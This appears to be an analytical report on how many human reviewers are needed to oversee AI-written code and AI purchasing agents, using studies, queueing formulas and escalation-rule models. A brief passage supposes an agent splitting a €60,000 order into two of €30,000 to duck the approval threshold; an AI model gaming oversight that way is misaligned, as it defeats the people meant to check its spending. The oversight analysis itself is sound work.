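Much of the old review may have been unnecessary. When a change causes trouble, programmers often undo it with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests after the surge than before it. He and colleagues also checked how often developers had to repair their own recent work. Within seven days of merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

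If a third of changes can skip human review without more of them going wrong, reviewing every change was a poor use of programmers' time. A company in this position could reasonably hire no additional reviewers.

But the number of reverts still grew, though more slowly than the number of pull requests. At the level of AI use that developers had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The total matters because customers are affected by the number of failures, not the percentage. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than anything else the researchers counted. AI may have helped developers clear a backlog of old faults, or it may have introduced new ones. The researchers can't tell which because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

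Rare harm is even harder to detect. If human review used to catch one serious security hole in every 2,000 pull requests, raising the unreviewed share from 11% to 32% would let through about two more holes in every 20,000 merged changes. Two more would not noticeably change the revert rate, but either could cost more than all the reviewers' salaries. Some damage also appears slowly, because code that works but is badly organised may cause no reverts for years and then make every later change more expensive. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

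Review also teaches people how the program works. A programmer who has read a colleague's changes to the billing system can repair it when that colleague is on holiday. Counting reverts doesn't measure this knowledge, and a company may notice that it is missing only when something breaks in code that no employee has read.

The evidence is fairly good that cutting human review didn't cause an immediate rise in obvious failures at this company, but weak that the company can do without the review. A direct test would be to have experienced programmers review, with ample time, a random sample of the changes that nobody reviewed or that somebody approved without comment. If about 5% had a serious defect, a sample of about 200 changes would be enough to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 100 hours.

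The same test would help to interpret silent approvals. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and had nothing to add, or may have clicked without looking, as most testers did with the dangerous commands planted in Claude Code. The study does not report reading times, which could distinguish the two cases.

### Equal counts, unequal work

He and colleagues found that pull requests got larger, even though developers could have cheated the company's target by splitting one change into several small ones. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. A planner who counted pull requests would therefore underestimate the growth in work.

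The size of the underestimate depends on the average used. The median pull request grew by 74%, but the company's figures for lines and pull requests per developer imply that the mean grew by only about 16%, from 247 lines to 288. The mean grew less because a few enormous changes dominated it both before and after. The total amount of reading depends on the mean, so multiplying the hours by the growth in the median would greatly overstate the amount of reading.

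Sorting pull requests into a few sizes avoids the choice. The shares below are the company's, and the minutes are only examples:

| Lines changed | Minutes per review | Share before | Share in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 3 | 31% | 22% |
| 11 to 499 | 15 | 59% | 64% |
| 500 or more | 60 | 10% | 14% |

With these effort weights, 100 of the old pull requests take 26.3 hours to review and 100 of the new ones take 31.1. When the volume also grows by a factor of 3.1, total review hours grow by a factor of 3.7. A team that started with 100 reviewers now needs 367, rather than the 310 it would need based on volume alone.

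Actual review times have to come from timing careful reviews. The best-known figures are old and describe reviews of code written by people. SmartBear, which sells code review software, studied programmers at Cisco in 2006 and recommended reading 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, because reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in larger or faster reviews. An older guideline for formal inspections allows only 150 lines an hour. These speeds may not suit code from an AI agent, which may be tidier on the surface and wrong in less familiar ways.

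The old speeds are still useful for a rough check on whether a workload is possible. In April 2026 the average developer at He and colleagues' company changed about 12,500 lines, up from about 5,200. At 400 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would take 31 hours, compared with 13 before. A colleague with 5 productive hours a day and 21 working days has 105 hours a month, so this reading would take up 30% of them. At 150 lines an hour, the reading would take 83 hours, or nearly 80%. Some of those lines are probably tests or routine edits that a reviewer can skim, so the actual review time should be lower.

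Very large changes seem to get less attention than their size requires. At Salesforce, a business software company, pull requests regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviewing 1,000 lines would take at least two hours at SmartBear's maximum speed. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or even fell, which they took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging properly with the changes. They were introducing Salesforce's own review tool and gave no times. Any company can run the same check by plotting its review time against lines changed. If review time stops rising above some size, that size is probably near the limit of what the company's reviewers actually read.

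The number of lines changed measures effort but is a poor guide to consequences. A one-line change to a password check can expose every customer, while 2,000 lines of new tests may be harmless. A company could use the size of a change to set how many minutes to allow for review, and the part of the program it touches to decide whether a person must review it.

### Whether AI-written changes take longer to review

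He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others that the same developer submitted in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target took effect, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They also received about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision.

The 20% is elapsed time, most of which may be waiting, so adding it to the effort weight for AI-written code would be a mistake. If a reviewer reads for ten minutes, asks a question and gets an answer the next afternoon, the recorded time is more than a day. The changes the company labels as AI-written may also differ in other ways, such as being more complicated than their length suggests.

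Elapsed time does reveal a shortage of reviewers. Before the surge, 90% of the merged pull requests that got a commented review were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved edit. That figure rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The same measure for all merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them bypassed careful human review. A manager who watched only the overall figure would have concluded that the shortage was over.

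*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses much broader data, covering about 300 million work events at 718 firms. It compares firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The last result differs from He and colleagues' finding of no extra rounds, possibly because Chen and Stratton measure effects on a whole firm, including any added load on its reviewers, while He and colleagues compare changes by the same developer. Both studies suggest that the old review time is too low an estimate for AI-written code.

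### Reviews by other AI systems

By the available measures, automated reviewers did not fully replace the lost human attention at the company He and colleagues studied, since human reviews with comments still took longer than before the surge. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) similarly reports that surveyed developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. Perhaps teams adopt AI review because they are already overwhelmed, which would hide any benefit.

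*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects as they moved from human reviewers to language models and then to agents. Reviews that an agent started, or in which several agents took part, tended to reach a decision faster but were not better. Faster reviews of the same quality would still help a company short of reviewers. However, the projects chose when to use agents and may have given them the easier changes, which could explain the faster decisions.

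Some companies have gone further. According to *Level Up!*, StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The company therefore has no human review to staff, but it also has no human reviewer who might notice a mistake that the AI author and the AI reviewer both make.

He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review, setting targets for the number and thoroughness of human reviews, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more. Deciding in advance sets the share of each type of change that people review, which is a term in the staffing identity. That share should help determine the staffing level, but at their company it fell as the pressure grew, so it was partly a result of the staffing level.

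### Much more code, slightly more software

The number of products a company expects to ship is easier to forecast than the number of pull requests, but it would be a poor basis for sizing its review team, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common. They then added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

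| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

At these multiples, a team that used to produce 100 pull requests and 10 releases a month would produce 250 pull requests and 13 releases. A planner who scaled the review staff with releases would add 30% more reviewers, although the number of changes to review had risen by 150%. Scaling with lines of code would add too many reviewers, partly because AI tends to write longer code.

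Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks, meaning later stages that still depend on people. In their model, when the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The parameter θ measures how much the stage depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data has θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so ρ is about −3. Doubling the amount of code then increases the next stage's output by only 43%, and even unlimited code would increase it by at most 59%. If human effort doubled as well, output would double. Under these assumptions, a company whose agents had already doubled its code would gain a lot from extra reviewers.

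That conclusion is only as reliable as the model, which its creators call highly stylised. They fitted it to autocomplete from 2022, and it substantially underpredicts the effect of agents on commits and pull requests, probably because agents do some of the later work too. The data also don't measure review time directly. Releases could lag for other reasons, for example if a team ships every two weeks and puts more into each release.

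Chen and Stratton counted completed tasks instead of releases, and their results make that last explanation less likely to be complete. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of completed tasks did not clearly increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. They found no sign that the tasks had become larger. They attribute the gap to code review, which they could observe directly. A firm in that position already has too few reviewers, so finished code waits to be read.

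## A purchasing agent: from decision count to number of staff

A company whose reviewers work through the previous day's decisions can calculate how many reviewers it needs from the number of decisions to review and the time each one takes. If the agent has to wait for approval, the company also needs to know how unevenly requests arrive, because reviewers who are idle during a quiet period can't use that time on requests that arrive later.

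*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design for software that enforces a company's rules on an agent while it runs. Its main example is an agent that buys from suppliers. The agent places ordinary orders by itself. When an order is for €50,000 or more, the software holds it and passes it to a purchasing manager, who can approve, change or refuse it. If nobody has decided after 600 seconds, the software refuses the order. Besanson presents this as one reading of Article 14 of the EU AI Act and leaves each company to choose its own amount and time limit.

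With refusal as the default, no order goes through unchecked when reviewers are short, but the company loses orders. Some of these will matter, such as an order for a spare part for a stopped production line.

### How long orders wait

The budget below is an invented example, and its volumes and review times don't come from Besanson. An agent places 600 orders an hour, and 4% need approval, so 24 an hour reach the reviewers. A review takes 5 minutes on average, so one reviewer can do 12 an hour.

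The staffing identity gives 24 × 5 ÷ 60, or 2 hours of work in every hour, which suggests two reviewers. Two would be enough if an order arrived every two and a half minutes and every review took exactly five. With uneven arrivals, both reviewers are sometimes idle. Two reviewers have to work constantly to keep up, so they have no spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell, and on average the queue keeps growing.

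Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' available time that arriving work takes up:

ρ = λ ÷ (c × μ)

Here λ is the number of requests an hour, c is the number of reviewers, and μ is the number of reviews one reviewer can do in an hour. Utilisation is 100% with two reviewers and 67% with three. Waiting times stabilise only when utilisation is below 100%.

The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish telephone engineer, gives the chance P that an arriving order finds every reviewer busy. It assumes that orders arrive independently of each other and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are shorter than average and a few are much longer. With a = λ ÷ μ,

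P = B ÷ (Σ aᵏ/k! + B), summing over k from 0 to c − 1, where B = (aᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

For three reviewers, a is 24 ÷ 12 = 2, and B is (8 ÷ 6) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 4. The sum is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. P is therefore 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. Two more formulas turn this into waiting times:

mean wait = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

share waiting longer than t = P × e^(−(cμ − λ) × t)

Three reviewers can do 36 reviews an hour and 24 orders arrive each hour, which leaves room for 12 more reviews. The mean wait is 0.444 ÷ 12 = 0.037 hours, or 133 seconds. Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so the share of orders that wait longer than that is 0.444 × e^(−2), or 6%.

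| Reviewers | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Wait over 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | – | Grows without limit | – |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 133 seconds | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 26 seconds | 0.3% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 6 seconds | 0.01% |

Besanson judges a queue by comparing its mean wait with the time limit. With three reviewers, the mean wait is 133 seconds, far below the limit of 600, yet they would reach about 1.4 orders an hour too late. With a fourth reviewer, only one order would be late every 13 hours. A company should therefore set a target for the share of late orders and not rely on the mean.

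The four reviewers also have to share one queue. If the company splits them into two pairs, each serving a division that sends 12 orders an hour, the mean wait rises from 26 seconds to 100 seconds and the late share from 0.3% to 4.5%, because one pair can be idle while orders wait for the other. Content moderation teams divided by language have the same problem.

### What happens at ten minutes

The table counts only the time before a reviewer opens the order. In Besanson's design, the clock also runs during the review, until the reviewer decides. If review times are exponential with an average of 5 minutes, 13.5% of reviews last longer than 10 minutes, and the software would refuse those orders while somebody was still reading them. When the wait is included, 16% of orders would have no decision after ten minutes with four reviewers, and 26% with three. Hiring more reviewers can't bring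 that share below 13.5%. The company could stop the clock when a reviewer opens the order, as the rest of this budget assumes, or allow more time.

The software hasn't placed the order yet, so nothing becomes irreversible after ten minutes. The limit reflects how long the business is willing to wait, and a short one raises staffing costs. With a 30-minute limit, three reviewers would be late for only 0.1% of orders, a smaller share than with four reviewers and a ten-minute limit.

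Erlang C also ignores the refusals. It assumes every order stays in the queue until somebody reviews it, but a refused order leaves, and the orders behind it move up. An extended version of the formula that allows for this gives refusals of about 2% with three reviewers, not 6%, and under 0.2% with four. With two reviewers, the queue stays short instead of growing forever, because the software refuses about 15% of the large orders unread. A manager who watched only the length of the queue might therefore think that two reviewers were enough. If the agent resubmits refused orders, they rejoin the queue, so refusals no longer shorten it.

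The review time matters as much as the number of reviewers. If reviews take 7.5 minutes, four reviewers are busy 75% of the time, the mean wait is 229 seconds, and about 13% of orders wait too long. A fifth reviewer would reduce that share to 1.6%, and a sixth to 0.2%. A planner who timed a few easy orders could easily estimate a review time well below 7.5 minutes.

### Setting the rule and the staff together

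In many companies, lawyers or finance managers would write the escalation rule and someone else would decide how many reviewers to hire. Besanson argues that the two decisions can't be made separately, because the rule determines how many requests the reviewers receive. The next table keeps four reviewers and 5-minute reviews, and changes only the share of the 600 orders that need approval.

| Share escalated | Reviews an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Wait over 600 seconds |
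|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 | 50% | 26 seconds | 0.3% |
| 5% | 30 | 63% | 64 seconds | 1.6% |
| 6% | 36 | 75% | 153 seconds | 7% |
| 7% | 42 | 88% | 443 seconds | 27% |
| 8% | 48 | 100% | Grows without limit | – |

A modest change to the rule can cause a jump of this size. Besanson tested the design on simulated orders with a median of about €4,900 and a few very large ones. A limit of €50,000 sends 2.7% of these orders to review, a limit of €40,000 sends 4%, and a limit of €27,000 sends 8%. If a cautious manager lowered the limit from €40,000 to €27,000, the four reviewers would be unable to keep up, and the software would start refusing large orders that nobody had read.

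One of Besanson's remedies for a slow queue is to tighten the rule so that it escalates earlier. This could help if reviewers had more time for the same cases. But Besanson also notes that a tighter rule produces more escalations, which would make the queue longer.

The simulation also shows why cases should be weighted by effort, as Medicare does with doctors' services. It produced 160 escalations per 1,000 orders, about 134 for new suppliers and 26 for large amounts. Besanson allowed 6 minutes for every case, which makes 16 hours of work, and two reviewers had a comfortable utilisation of 42%. But the paper's sample specification for such an agent allows 30 minutes for a new-supplier case, with a separate reviewer and a four-hour limit. At that rate, the new-supplier cases take 67 hours and the total rises to about 70 hours, more than four times the simulated workload.

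### From seats to people

Four reviewers on duty means four seats that somebody has to fill whenever the agent is working. The number of people is

people = seats × hours covered a week ÷ productive hours per person a week

If each reviewer has 30 productive hours a week, covering a 40-hour week takes 4 × 40 ÷ 30 = 5.3 people, and round-the-clock cover takes 4 × 168 ÷ 30 = 22.4. The company needs 5 or 22 full-time reviewers, plus a part-timer. The 30 hours are more than the 25 in earlier examples because these reviewers spend half their time waiting for an order. At 25 hours, the company would need 6.4 or 26.9 people.

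The staffing identity alone would have given 2.7 people for office hours, which is 80 hours of review a week divided by 30 hours per person. The company pays for the other half of the team to keep waits short. Reviewers can do other work between orders if they can drop it as soon as an order arrives.

Nights and weekends need a separate calculation. If only 6 large orders an hour arrive outside office hours, two seats are enough, with 0.5% of orders waiting too long. Four seats for the 40 office hours and two for the other 128 add up to 416 hours a week (4 × 40 + 2 × 128), which takes about 14 people instead of 22. Besanson's sample specification reduces cover further by having purchasing managers on duty only from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. After hours, an on-call manager takes the requests, and the software rejects orders if nobody is available.

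These people only answer requests, and somebody also has to supervise the agents between requests. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) includes both kinds of work in a simulation of software teams that combine people and AI agents. Each supervised agent takes 2.5 hours of developers' time a week, and each escalation takes a mid-level developer about 2 hours. Before running a team, the simulation checks that its developers have enough time to supervise the agents. In a team of four, each developer works 40 hours a week and spends 3 of them communicating with colleagues, which leaves the team 148 hours. Without good documentation to speed up supervision, 59 agents would take up nearly all of that time. In this model, a backlog of escalations also makes agents slower and more likely to escalate again, which adds to the backlog.

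Herbold searched for the cheapest team in 432 scenarios. Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than all-human teams, while weaker agents gave no consistent advantage. Bugs that reached customers were the largest cost, and 61% of the agent budget went to finding bugs. At realistic development speeds, the cheapest teams still spent more on developers than on agents.

These results depend on the 2.5 hours, which Herbold assumed because nobody has measured how long supervision takes. A fixed time per agent would also suit purchasing badly, since an agent that places 10 orders a week would get as much supervision as one that places 10,000. A purchasing team could budget a few hours a week for each agent's rules and permissions, and add time for escalations separately.

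### Why waits can grow when the average review gets shorter

A company may try to save reviewer time by having AI prepare each case, for example by drafting a recommendation that a person only has to check. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how this can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. They treat the human team as a single server, for which

mean wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × mean time per task

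Here v is the variance of the task times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every task takes the same time and 1 if the times are exponentially distributed, as in Erlang C.

In the paper's example, a task takes 1 hour by hand and v is 0.10. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses, which later adds an average of 2.3 hours of work. The mean falls to 0.85 hours and v rises to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the mean wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. A long task delays every task that arrives while it lasts, so a few very long ones can outweigh many small savings. When more than 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, the team working by hand has so little spare capacity that the lower average matters more, and AI shortens the wait.

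Orders that come back with errors can raise the average review time in the purchasing budget from 5 minutes to 7.5. Suppose one large order in ten comes back after approval, perhaps because the agent ordered the wrong quantity, and takes a reviewer 25 minutes to sort out. This adds an average of 2.5 minutes per large order. With four reviewers, about 13% of orders would then wait too long, as described earlier, and the occasional 25-minute case would probably make the waits worse than the formula predicts. A planner who timed only the first review would miss this extra work, so the log needs to link each returned order to its original approval.

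Bursts of orders also lengthen waits. An agent that checks stock once an hour and sends all its orders together violates the assumption that orders arrive independently. If the orders aren't urgent, the company can have the agent spread them over the hour, which costs much less than hiring another reviewer.

Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how carefully a reviewer should check when other work is waiting. The reviewer sees warning signs in each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance is above a threshold:

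threshold = θ ÷ (κ × K)

K is the cost of an error that gets through, κ is how quickly the reviewer finds errors, and θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everyone waiting. The reviewer approves a draft unchecked if its chance of an error is below a threshold. As the queue gets busier, θ rises, and so does the threshold. In one example, risky drafts become more common, which gives the same team more work, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. For a draft with a 50% chance of an error, the best checking time falls from 46 minutes to 13.

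Even a fresh, conscientious reviewer would read less to keep other tasks from waiting. Unlike the fall in detection that comes with fatigue, this requires no loss of attention. The behaviour is predicted by the model rather than observed, and the model assumes that reviewers can correctly judge the risks and weigh errors against delays. Still, a short queue doesn't prove that a company has enough staff, because the reviewers may be keeping it short by reading less.

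### Escalation rules that respond to the queue

If busy reviewers are going to check less anyway, it may be better for the software to send them less, according to a rule that somebody has approved. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out what such a rule should look like. Each task has a risk score from 0 to 1, and the software escalates it when

expected cost of the AI's mistakes ≥ cost of a review + cost of the delay to other tasks

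The last term depends on the backlog, so the score needed for escalation rises as the queue grows. In the simulation, the expected cost of leaving a task to the AI is 50 times the square of its score, and a review costs 2. With no delay cost, the software escalates tasks that score 0.2 or more, because 50 × 0.2² = 2. If adding a task to the queue would create a delay cost of 6, the cut-off rises to 0.4. With a delay cost of 16, it rises to 0.6.

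The cut-off should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, for instance because suppliers have changed their invoice formats. If its mistakes become twice as harmful, the cut-off falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and more tasks go to people even though they are already busy. This result holds only if the extra harm from mistakes outweighs the extra congestion, as Wang and Rachev assume.

In the paper's simulation, the adaptive rule cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed cut-off, but the comparison is unconvincing. Under the fixed rule, five reviewers had an average of 0.22 tasks between them, so they were idle about 96% of the time. At the paper's stated costs, a fixed rule that sent the riskiest 42% of tasks to people would cost about 23 a minute. If the reported costs are also per minute, as they appear to be, that is less than the 26 for the adaptive rule. The simulation therefore doesn't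 show how much an adaptive rule would save. The mathematical argument for raising the cut-off as the queue grows doesn't depend on the simulation, but it assumes that human reviewers never make mistakes.

An adaptive rule also has disadvantages the model leaves out. Two identical orders could get different treatment at 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., which would be hard to explain to an auditor. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that people who learn a predictable threshold can aim just below it, and a dishonest supplier could wait for the afternoon rush. The company could keep a fixed limit for the largest orders, let the rule vary only for medium-sized ones, and check a few of the rest at random.

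No rule can make up for too few reviewers. Wang and Rachev define a minimum safe workload as the tasks too risky to leave to the AI, averaged over good and bad periods. If this workload exceeds the reviewers' capacity, the queue grows without limit or unsafe tasks go unreviewed. But keeping it below capacity isn't enough when orders expire after ten minutes. Suppose 4% of the 600 hourly orders need review four-fifths of the time, and 8% need it the other fifth, when the AI is unreliable. The average is 28.8 reviews an hour, well within the 48 that four reviewers can do. During the unreliable periods, though, 48 arrive an hour, so utilisation reaches 100% and many orders expire.

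### When requests exceed capacity

Suppose the number of orders the agent handles doubles to 1,200 an hour, 48 of which need review. Four reviewers can't keep up, so the company has to change something.

**Hiring** is the only option that keeps both the agent's speed and the existing rule. It also costs less than it first appears, because a larger team absorbs peaks more easily. When requests double, keeping late orders at about 0.5% takes six seats, not eight. Filling six seats requires 8 people for office hours or 34 for round-the-clock cover. However, recruiting and training can take months, and if the agent's business doubles again, the company will be short of reviewers before the new people have settled in.

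**Slowing the agent** takes effect immediately and is just as quick to reverse. Limiting the agent to 600 orders an hour brings reviews back to 24 without weakening any check. But half the orders then wait before they reach the agent, and some will miss a price or a delivery date. If demand stays at 1,200 an hour, the backlog never clears. Slowing the agent is a sensible first response to a sudden overload if urgent orders can go first, but it doesn't solve a permanent shortage.

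The company can also tell the agent about the rules so that it attempts fewer orders that need approval. Besanson argues that when a queue is saturated, halving escalations this way does more good than adding reviewers, though the simulation didn't test this claim. An agent could properly reduce escalations by choosing an approved supplier, but it could also split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000, which would lower the escalation rate without changing the spending. The company would need to add up related orders before counting the lower rate as an improvement.

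**Escalating less** has no immediate cost. In Besanson's mix of orders, raising the limit from €40,000 to about €58,000 would halve the reviews. It would also let through 24 orders an hour, together worth more than €1 million, without the review they used to get. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often the agent gets those orders wrong.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to decide. In this model, checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below

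κ ÷ (c − R)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error, c is the time lost later if an error is missed, and R is the time it takes to repair an error found in review. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the break-even rate is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is that low, a company would have to check 352 orders in a row without finding an error. At 24 orders an hour, that takes about 15 hours. If c is 6,000 minutes instead, the company would have to check about 3,600 orders without finding an error, which takes 150 hours. The checks have to be careful, because a reviewer who misses most errors will also report a long run of orders without errors.

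In Lijo's model, trusting the agent too much loses the company time. When more than 8.5% of the agent's work is wrong, a person who believes its error rate is a tenth of the true rate spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but the missed errors leave the company 33 minutes worse off per task overall. The faster reviews would look like a gain in the staffing figures unless the company also recorded the later losses from missed errors.

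**Blocking a class of action** is the surest way to reduce the number of escalations. In Besanson's simulation, refusing every order from a new supplier would remove 134 of the 160. The company would also choose what to refuse, whereas the time limit refuses whatever is in the queue on a busy afternoon. But blocking would turn away cheaper and better suppliers, and staff who need something from a new supplier would probably buy it outside the system. Blocking suits actions that the business can do without or can hand back entirely to people.

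**An automated first review** can handle far more requests than any team of people. It can also be more accurate. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, an automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. For purchasing, simple rules can check an order against its contract price or a supplier against a sanctions list. Besanson prefers such rules to a second language model, which would be slower and could be as unpredictable as the agent it checks.

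The saving depends on how much human time remains. Suppose a person spends 1 minute on each order that the software has already checked, and 5% of those orders come back later and take 20 minutes each. The average is 2 minutes instead of 5. Adapting a formula from Bartolucci and Vivo, the share of requests that must go through the automated check to bring the workload down to a target is

share = (current workload − target) ÷ (requests an hour × hours saved per request)

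The 48 requests create 4 hours of work every hour. To bring that back to 2 hours, the share must be (4 − 2) ÷ (48 × 0.05) = 83%. If 20% of the checked orders came back instead of 5%, the average would return to 5 minutes and the automated check would save no time.

Like a busy person, an AI reviewer can also check less when told that errors are rare. Lijo had one model check briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings, each containing nine figures. When Lijo told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the stated rate was ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. This was one model on one kind of task, but it suggests that a company should test an AI reviewer with known errors and not just tell it how reliable the agent is.

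### Load limits and planted errors

All these calculations treat a reviewer's twentieth order of the day like the first. A team therefore also needs the load limits that Reid and colleagues recommend. To show whether reviewers are within their limits, they suggest tracking six figures:

- the age of the requests in the queue
- approvals per hour
- the time a reviewer spends on each request
- the escalation rate
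- how often reviewers overrule the agent
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch

These figures are most useful together. If approvals per hour rise, time per request falls, and the queue stays short, the team may have become more skilled, or it may be raising its threshold as Bartolucci and Vivo predict. The catch rate for planted errors can distinguish between these two explanations.

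In the original budget, 960 large orders arrive in a 40-hour week and 5.3 people share them, so each person reviews 36 a day. If tests show that reviewers catch fewer errors after their 30th order of the day, the limit is 150 orders per person per week, and the company needs 6.4 people. The limit adds about one person even though waiting times were already acceptable. For round-the-clock cover with the same flow of orders, the number of staff rises from 22.4 to 26.9.

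To find that limit, the company can plant orders with known faults, such as a price ten times the contract rate or bank details that don't match the supplier's. With one planted order for every 50 real ones, the team would see about four a day. A test with 61 planted orders, the same number as for permission prompts, would therefore take 16 working days. The company has to make sure an approved fake never reaches a supplier.

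The ten-minute rule can inflate the results of this test. If a planted order expires in the queue, the software refuses it, and that refusal could be miscounted as an error the reviewers caught. A busier team would let more planted orders expire, so its reviewers would appear to perform better. The test should count only orders that somebody opened and decided, and report the expired ones separately.

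Replaying past orders can also reveal subtle mistakes that nobody would think to plant, though the people who judge those orders can be wrong even with ample time. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people, to keep their skills up. A buyer could choose the supplier for a few orders a week without seeing the agent's choice, and any orders where the two choices differed would give the company more cases to examine.

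A limit only helps if something happens when the team reaches it. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent themselves, but they report no trial of their load limits. In the purchasing example, the software could hold back new orders from the agent once every reviewer on duty had reached 30, before orders began to expire in the queue.
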